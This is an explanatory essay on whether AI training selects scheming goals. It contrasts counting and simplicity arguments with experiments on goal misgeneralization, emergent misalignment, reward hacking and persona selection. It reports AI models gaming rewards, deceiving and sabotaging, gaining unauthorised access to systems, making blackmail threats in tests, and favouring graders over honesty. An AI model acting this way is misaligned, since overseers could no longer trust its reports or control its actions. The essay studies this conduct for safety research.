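*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* gives this evidence only briefly. Deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallow ones, which would struggle with the long chains of reasoning that scheming seems to need. Networks also tend to learn functions whose output changes only slightly when the input changes slightly, while a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. Both points are relevant but too general to support a figure as low as 0.1%. A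 language model can work around limited depth by writing out its reasoning, and ordinary tasks also require abrupt changes of behaviour, as when a single "not" reverses an instruction.

The essay also leaves out two of Carlsmith's arguments, which depend on the order of events in training, not only on which AIs would score well at the end. An AI might acquire a long-term goal early on, because pursuing that goal happens to earn reward, and start scheming once it understands its situation. Or the easiest way for gradient descent to improve an AI's score might be to give it a long-term goal that makes scoring well worthwhile. Scheming goals are so varied that one may be only a small change from whatever goal the AI already has. But gradient descent works in small steps, each of which should improve the score, and Carlsmith isn't sure that it could turn another kind of AI into a schemer this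 way.

In a March 2024 memo that drew on a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay, the AI researcher Alex Turner wrote that the counting arguments provide almost no evidence that AI systems will become schemers. Turner had earlier used counting arguments in two papers on whether AI systems seek power, and he now jokes that those arguments were irrelevant.

Turner's claim is narrower than Belrose and Pope's estimate. It covers systems that learn by predicting text and then receive light training from human feedback. It excludes systems deliberately trained to act as autonomous agents, which is a large exception because developers now train many systems to do long tasks on their own. Turner also said he wasn't arguing that alignment is easy. In his view, a sound counting argument would have to compare how much of the space of network parameters leads to scheming with how much doesn't, which is far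 harder than counting functions.

### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who takes scheming seriously, agreed that counting functions is a mistake but denied ever doing it. He argued that one should count programs or parameter settings instead, and that a proper count predicts generalisation.

He illustrated this with data points that lie on a straight line. Many different programs compute the same line, and we can make more by adding comments, which a computer ignores. So there are many ways to learn the line, although there seems to be only one, compared with countless ways to memorise the points.

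Another participant in the discussion gave a numerical example in which every program fills exactly one megabyte, or 8 million bits. A program that memorises the data in a table taking up half of this space leaves 4 million bits free, which allows 2^4,000,000 variations. A program that computes the right rule in one kilobyte leaves 7,992,000 bits free, which allows 2^7,992,000 variations. Programs that compute the rule therefore vastly outnumber those that store the table, although counting functions instead of programs suggests the opposite.

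A program could also follow the rule on the training data and produce nonsense everywhere else. It would need extra code to recognise the training data, and every extra bit of code halves the number of variations. If the training examples are a random selection, recognising them may take nearly as much code as memorising them. But a schemer only has to judge whether it could get away with misbehaving, which a capable AI may be able to do anyway. So the fact that networks seldom memorise is weaker evidence against scheming than the parody implies.

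Belrose found the count of programs even less convincing than the count of functions. Hubinger's calculation was a version of Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers all possible programs and gives shorter ones more weight. Belrose called it "physically unrealizable" and saw no reason why conclusions about it should apply to gradient descent. Deep learning adjusts the parameters of a network of fixed size and structure rather than searching through programs of every length.

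Hubinger answered that he had used Solomonoff induction only to expose an error in the parody, and that one could easily restrict the count to programs of a fixed size. He said he would be happy to count the parameter settings of real networks, but he thought nobody understood them well enough to do so effectively. Belrose replied that whether more settings produce schemers than honest systems is then an empirical question, and that the answer could easily turn out to be no.

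Turner doubted that Hubinger's argument had been about parameter settings. In an earlier talk, Hubinger had compared three kinds of well-behaved AI to Jesus Christ, who wants what God wants, Martin Luther, who follows the Bible, and Blaise Pascal, who behaves well because of what might happen later. Hubinger said there was essentially one Christ, several Luthers and a huge number of Pascals. But even a single function corresponds to a vast number of parameter settings. If a network layer has 100 different neurons, we can rearrange them, along with their connections, in 100! ways (about 9 × 10^157) without changing what the network does. Hubinger said he had simplified the argument for a talk.

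Carlsmith, Belrose, Hubinger and Turner all reject the inference from "more functions do this" to "training will probably do this". They still disagree about which measure is right for real networks, and nobody in the exchange calculated the share of parameter settings that leads to scheming.

### Counting and simplicity as one calculation

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argued in the same discussion that counting and simplicity are two ways of looking at the same thing. Many more sentences start with "The goal is" than read "The goal is helpfulness", and "The goal is" is also shorter. If a specification stops early, random bits can fill the rest, and whatever they encode becomes the goal.

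We can test this with strings of 16 bits, of which there are 65,536. Suppose the first bit says whether an AI is honest or a schemer, and a five-bit code gives its goal. An honest AI must have one particular goal out of 32, so six of its bits are fixed and ten are free, which allows 2^10, or 1,024, strings. A schemer can have any of the 32 goals, but it may need some extra fixed bits for the machinery of planning and deception:

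| Extra bits for scheming | Honest strings | Scheming strings | Schemers per honest AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 32,768 | 32 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 4 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1 |
| 7 | 1,024 | 256 | 1/4 |

Using simplicity instead of counts means starting from a weight of 1 and halving it for each fixed bit. The honest AI gets 1/2^6, or 1/64, which equals 1,024 out of 65,536. A schemer with three extra bits gets 1/2^4, or 1/16, which equals 4,096 out of 65,536. Byrnes is right that the two methods agree, at least when every string has the same weight.

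Schemers are more common only if their extra machinery takes fewer bits than they save by not having to specify a goal. Neither method can provide these two numbers for a real network.

Byrnes thinks needing this machinery puts schemers at little disadvantage, because the argument is about powerful AI systems, which we already assume can plan and deceive. An honest system would then contain the same machinery, and the ratio would return to 32 to 1. He accepts that a schemer also has to do more computing, since it must keep track of both the truth and the story it is telling, but he thinks this may count very little against scheming.

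Carlsmith guesses the opposite, that a schemer loses substantially more from the extra reasoning than it gains from having a simpler goal. An honest AI and a schemer would both need detailed concepts of honesty, reward and human values to do well in training, so a schemer saves only the bits needed to point its motives at the right concept, not the bits needed to describe that concept. Carlsmith also suggests that developers could put schemers at a greater disadvantage, for example by putting AI systems under more time pressure or by making real chances to escape harder to distinguish from traps.

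A further objection was that we can't draw conclusions from counting possibilities that have unequal weights. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the true chance of heads is close to 60%. The reply was that we can add up the weights instead, and that bad goals have more total weight than good ones on every reasonable weighting. That may be so, but the conclusion then depends on the weights, and someone has to show that they resemble the biases of real training.

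### What the training data cannot decide

Bayes' rule shows why the weights matter so much here. Louis (2024) considers a learner that rules out every function that gets a training example wrong and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. If a scheming function and an honest one both fit all the data, then

P(schemer | data) / P(honest | data) = P(schemer) / P(honest).

The probabilities on the right measure how often random parameters would produce each function before the network is trained. Training examples on which the two functions agree cancel out, so adding more of them would not change the odds, no matter how many were added, but an example on which a schemer revealed itself as a schemer would change the odds completely.

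Mingard and colleagues found that gradient descent roughly follows this rule in small networks. If it also does so in large language models, the dispute depends on the odds on the right-hand side and on how often training catches a schemer making a mistake. If the order of events in training matters more, these odds won't settle the dispute. These facts about training are unknown, and better reasoning about indifference can't establish them.

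Theorists have begun to study such odds in general terms. *From SLT to AIT* tries to connect real networks to a version of Solomonoff induction with limited computing power, which would partly answer Belrose's complaint. The paper derives limits on prediction errors, so finding out which goals a network is likely to acquire would take further work.

It isn't even clear which kind of simplicity is relevant. Carlsmith complains that discussions of the subject are often vague about this, although Hubinger specifically means the length of the code needed to write an algorithm down. A comment on *Simple versus short* interprets the post as saying that training favours programs that keep working when their inputs contain errors. These two standards can conflict, because a short program might fail if one bit is wrong, while a longer one that checks its work would keep working. If training favours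 robustness to errors, a schemer that could ruin its score by once mistaking a test for a chance to escape might be at a disadvantage, however simple its goal.

### A counting argument about counting arguments

The dispute resumed in May 2026, when a post on the forum LessWrong applied Bertrand's paradox to the goals of AI systems, arguing that a "random" goal is no better defined than a "random" chord of a circle. Describing something as complicated as a trained AI by its goal is like drawing the globe on a flat map. On a Mercator map, Greenland looks almost as large as Africa, which is about 14 times its size. Some goals may likewise seem to fill nearly all of the space of goals only because of how we chose to describe that space.

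One reader objected that this only moves the problem from counting goals to choosing a measure, because friendly goals are rare on almost every measure of the space of goals unless one builds in a preference for friendliness. The author replied that this objection was "a counting argument about counting arguments" and had the same weakness, since it depends on how one weights the measures. Dembski and Marks's claim that helpful searches are rare also depended on a choice of weighting.

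The reader's point still stands, because Bertrand's paradox doesn't show that every answer is equally sensible. The reader asked whether we should give a 50% chance to an AI that devotes itself to building anime cat-girls. The author said no, but preferred not to assign any probability when we know so little about how the goals arise. The reader thought this was impossible in practice. People reveal something about the odds they believe in if they would accept a bet that pays a billion dollars if humanity survives and costs one cent if it doesn't. The reader and the author disagree about how to reason under ignorance, and experiments on AI systems can't settle that, although they can teach us more about how the goals arise.

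The author gave a biological example of what a count leaves out. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but such animals commonly have legs because natural selection favoured them. The author argued that we don't know how hard it is to design a training process that favours harmless AI as strongly as natural selection favoured legs. Unlike Belrose and Pope, the author accepted that counting arguments provide some evidence, but thought this evidence was weaker when the count had less to do with how developers train their systems.

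The reader then made up some numbers to show what a count could contribute. A superintelligent network with random parameters might have a 1 in 10^9,999 chance of being friendly. Training it first on human text might raise that to about 20%, and further training might raise it to 50%. On these figures, learning that the AI started from human text changes the odds by almost 10,000 powers of ten, so even someone who accepts the count has to base nearly all of the final estimate on the details of training.

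## What trained models show about the goals that training selects

Researchers can study the details of training by experiment. They can train a network on data that several goals fit equally well, then change the situation so that the goals call for different behaviour.

### A coin at the end of every level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program to play a simple video game called CoinRun. They used reinforcement learning, which scores what a program does and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The program starts at the left of each level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns points only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same score.

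When the researchers moved the coin, the program generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging the enemies. It picked up some coins by accident. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained program got the coin in 59.1% of levels and a baseline program in 55.5%. The trained program may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

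When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the program became much better at going for the coin wherever it was.

People who expect training to produce bad goals can cite the first result, in which the program learned a different goal from the one its designers wanted, even though the reward was correct and the program scored well. Training on more levels of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because the intended goal and the learned one both fitted all of them.

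The second result is a problem for counting arguments. Suppose that in each of 1,000 new levels the program could either seek the coin or run right. There are 2^1,000, or about 10^301, possible combinations of choices, all compatible with a perfect record in training. Only one of them seeks the coin in every level. Training came much closer to that one than a count would suggest, presumably because seeking the coin is a simpler rule than most of the alternatives.

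A little variety in training isn't always enough to teach a program the intended goal. In a maze game, the researchers trained a program with a piece of cheese always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the program kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Less variety was enough in CoinRun, where *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that a program trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere.

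In another maze, researchers trained a program by rewarding it for reaching a yellow diagonal line. When they then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in the training data favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network or the training method.

The CoinRun program had learned more than "go right." One part of it chose the moves, and another estimated how well the game was going. The estimates were highest at the wall that ends the level. But when the researchers made that wall passable, the program went through it every time it got there, 114 times in all. The two parts had learned different goals, which fits Belrose and Pope's doubt that training produces a single slot that holds a goal.

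### Bad advice that spreads

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. The 6,000 examples were requests for computer code, with answers that contained security flaws. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

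Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. For each area they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on the correct answers didn't. One model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

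Misaligned answers usually remain a minority. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three fine-tuned models on 168 questions outside their training topics, asking each question eight times. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8% for the model trained on bad medical advice, 34.5% for risky financial advice and 27.3% for dangerous advice about sports. Such rates are hard to compare between experiments because they change substantially with the judge or threshold used to score the same answers (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026).

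### Why the broad rule is easier to learn

The training examples fit at least two rules, "give bad medical advice" and "give bad advice". Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues asked why models tend to learn the second. They found that a model can learn the narrow rule, but that the broad one is more efficient, meaning it lowers training error more for a given amount of change to the model. The broad rule is also more stable, meaning it holds up better under small disturbances to the model's parameters.

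A likely reason is that the narrow rule contains an extra condition. A model that gives bad advice only about medicine has to recognise medical questions and treat them differently.

When real models give bad medical advice, their advice on other subjects tends to get worse too. Equal weighting would again mislead, because it would imply that we can infer nothing about the other advice from the bad medical advice.

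Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether changing the course of training could lead a model to learn the narrow rule. They fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice while varying how the step size changed during training. No version fitted the advice equally well while showing meaningfully less misalignment elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues produced broad misalignment with even less information. They used reinforcement learning to reward a model for wrong answers, so it received only a score for each attempt, not a complete bad answer to copy. They inferred that the model might already contain a representation of general bad behaviour, which training only had to activate.

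To look for one, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. From 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they picked ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most important was a "toxic persona" feature, where a persona is a character the model can play. Strengthening this feature made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

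Picking one feature out of 2.1 million takes only about 21 bits of information, so a few thousand examples of bad car advice can easily select a villainous character that the model has already learned.

The same bias could help developers. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on insecure code, further fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the resulting misalignment. Owain Evans, who worked on the original study with Betley, has discussed with the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi the possibility that training a model on narrow good behaviour makes it better in general.

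Easy repairs deserve some suspicion, though, because a change in a model's style can easily look like a change in its character. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. At first, 40 good examples nearly eliminated the misalignment, and the second round of bad advice had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid improvement disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. Their result doesn't overturn Wang's, which came from a different model and different data.

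### How far the bad behaviour spreads

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that an evil persona takes over the whole model. They used the network's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how similar each of 822 questions from real users was to the fine-tuning data. The more similar a question was, the more misaligned the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance from the data and misalignment averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

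Li and colleagues found no such consistent pattern when they simply told the original models to act evil. They also rewrote medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. Such changes cut misalignment by about half on average.

So the model learns to behave badly beyond the training topic, but not everywhere. Personas may still be part of the explanation, since a question that resembles the training data might be more likely to bring out the bad persona.

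Ordinary fine-tuning may also cause some of the damage by weakening a model's earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers that people had written on a chemistry forum. The answers with the most downvotes caused more misalignment, but even the most popular answers caused some. Weakened safety training can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues saw strong effects in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, from November 2026, still describes the cause as contested.

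### When cheating in training pays

In all these experiments, researchers made a model worse on purpose, but reward hacking can cause similar damage by accident. A model hacks its reward when it scores well without doing the task properly, for example by exploiting a weakness in the tests that check its code.

In a late 2025 study, Anthropic researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training process. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model learned to cheat as expected, but it also began to deceive and sabotage. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found some of the same effect in their own training set-up (Golechha, Black and Bloom, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). Wang and colleagues had seen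 a weaker effect, with more deception but no broad misalignment.

According to The Decoder's headline, strictly forbidding the model to cheat made the result worse. This makes sense if training teaches more than the act itself. When cheating is forbidden but still earns a reward, the model also learns that disobedience is rewarded. If the instructions allow cheating, the model can do the same thing without disobeying. Rewarding the same behaviour can therefore reinforce quite different goals, depending on what the developers told the model beforehand.

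In a follow-up paper, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 tasks that they knew it could cheat on. They consider the resulting model a plausible picture of what ordinary training might produce if Anthropic made no serious effort to prevent cheating. In simulated tests, the model committed severe misconduct, including attacks on computer systems it had no permission to access. The version from before this training never made such attacks.

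Yet the model seemed well behaved in tests with no obvious grader. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or to gain reward beyond the current task. That matches one of the non-schemers in Carlsmith's gold coin example, the AI that wants reward in the current task. Someone counting possible goals would have thought a schemer more likely. But this is only one training run, and it doesn't rule out scheming, since a schemer would also try to look well behaved.

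### The characters in the training text

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which is called pretraining, and then train it to be a helpful assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If this is right, the pretraining text affects which goals the model can easily learn later.

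Two studies looked for the source of the bad characters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, identified features that control misalignment in four models, then searched a million web documents for text connected with those features. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a pattern of this kind in models before anyone had fine-tuned them to misbehave, and suggested that this pattern is why the broad rule is so easy to learn.

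Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied only the training text about AI. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios in which an AI assistant had to choose between a good action and a bad one, such as avoiding shutdown. The documents added to the training text described situations similar to some of these scenarios but not the others.

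| What the model read | Bad choices, matching scenarios | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up about 1% of the text. Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones, and the effect carried over to scenarios the examples didn't describe.

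Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same assistant training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples still did better than the one trained on ordinary text, choosing badly 9% of the time in the matching scenarios rather than 34%. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra stories of bad AI also ended up better than the ordinary one. This may be because bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has learned it clearly.

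These models were small, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well through a long task. Evidence from larger models points the same way but is less controlled. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, found that training on documents that only discuss Claude's tendency to cheat can increase or decrease a model's cheating. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic blames internet text about evil AI for Claude's use of blackmail in tests and says newer models no longer do this.

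All this makes a random draw from possible goals a poor model of training. It also weakens the claim that good goals are too narrow a target, because developers can make good characters easier to select. But the training text also contains villains, and a few thousand careless examples may be enough to select one of them instead.

### Where training still misses

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes actions that Claude should not have taken on real websites and systems. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form and got around restrictions on data that required payment or special access. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal impact.

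A month earlier, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) had covered four more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had instructions saying they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet.

The measured rate of such behaviour depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic found three of the four cases after searching about 141,000 test transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, a rate of one in 47,000. It later searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further cases as serious, so the rate for all four cases was one in 120 million. Most of the transcripts in the larger search gave Claude no opportunity to do anything similar, so the lower rate is less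 reassuring than it looks.

The incidents show that developers don't yet hit their target exactly, but they don't show which goal caused the mistakes. A model that simply tries too hard to finish its task could do all of these things. Qi and colleagues tentatively suggest that reward hacking in training contributed to the security incidents.

### What good behaviour leaves open

Good behaviour can be just as ambiguous, because a model might behave well only when it thinks a grader would reward it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish this motive from others, much as moving the coin did in CoinRun. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, graders reward a certain style of code while the company's leaders want the opposite style. The other copy's documents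 reverse these preferences. If both copies follow the grader, they will write code in opposite styles.

The researchers applied this method to several stages of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The model sided with the grader more as training went on. In another test, where keeping a promise meant failing the task, the later version's honesty depended much more than the earlier version's on whether the documents said that graders reward honesty. As a check, the researchers tried the method on a model that others had deliberately trained to cheat. The gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

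A high score on a safety test therefore can't show by itself whether a model is honest or is optimizing for the grader's approval, and more tests of the same kind won't help.

Developers can look for situations where the two motives lead to different behaviour, but they can test only the models they have. A more capable model may have options that no current test covers, just as Bensinger's general gains new options as his army grows.
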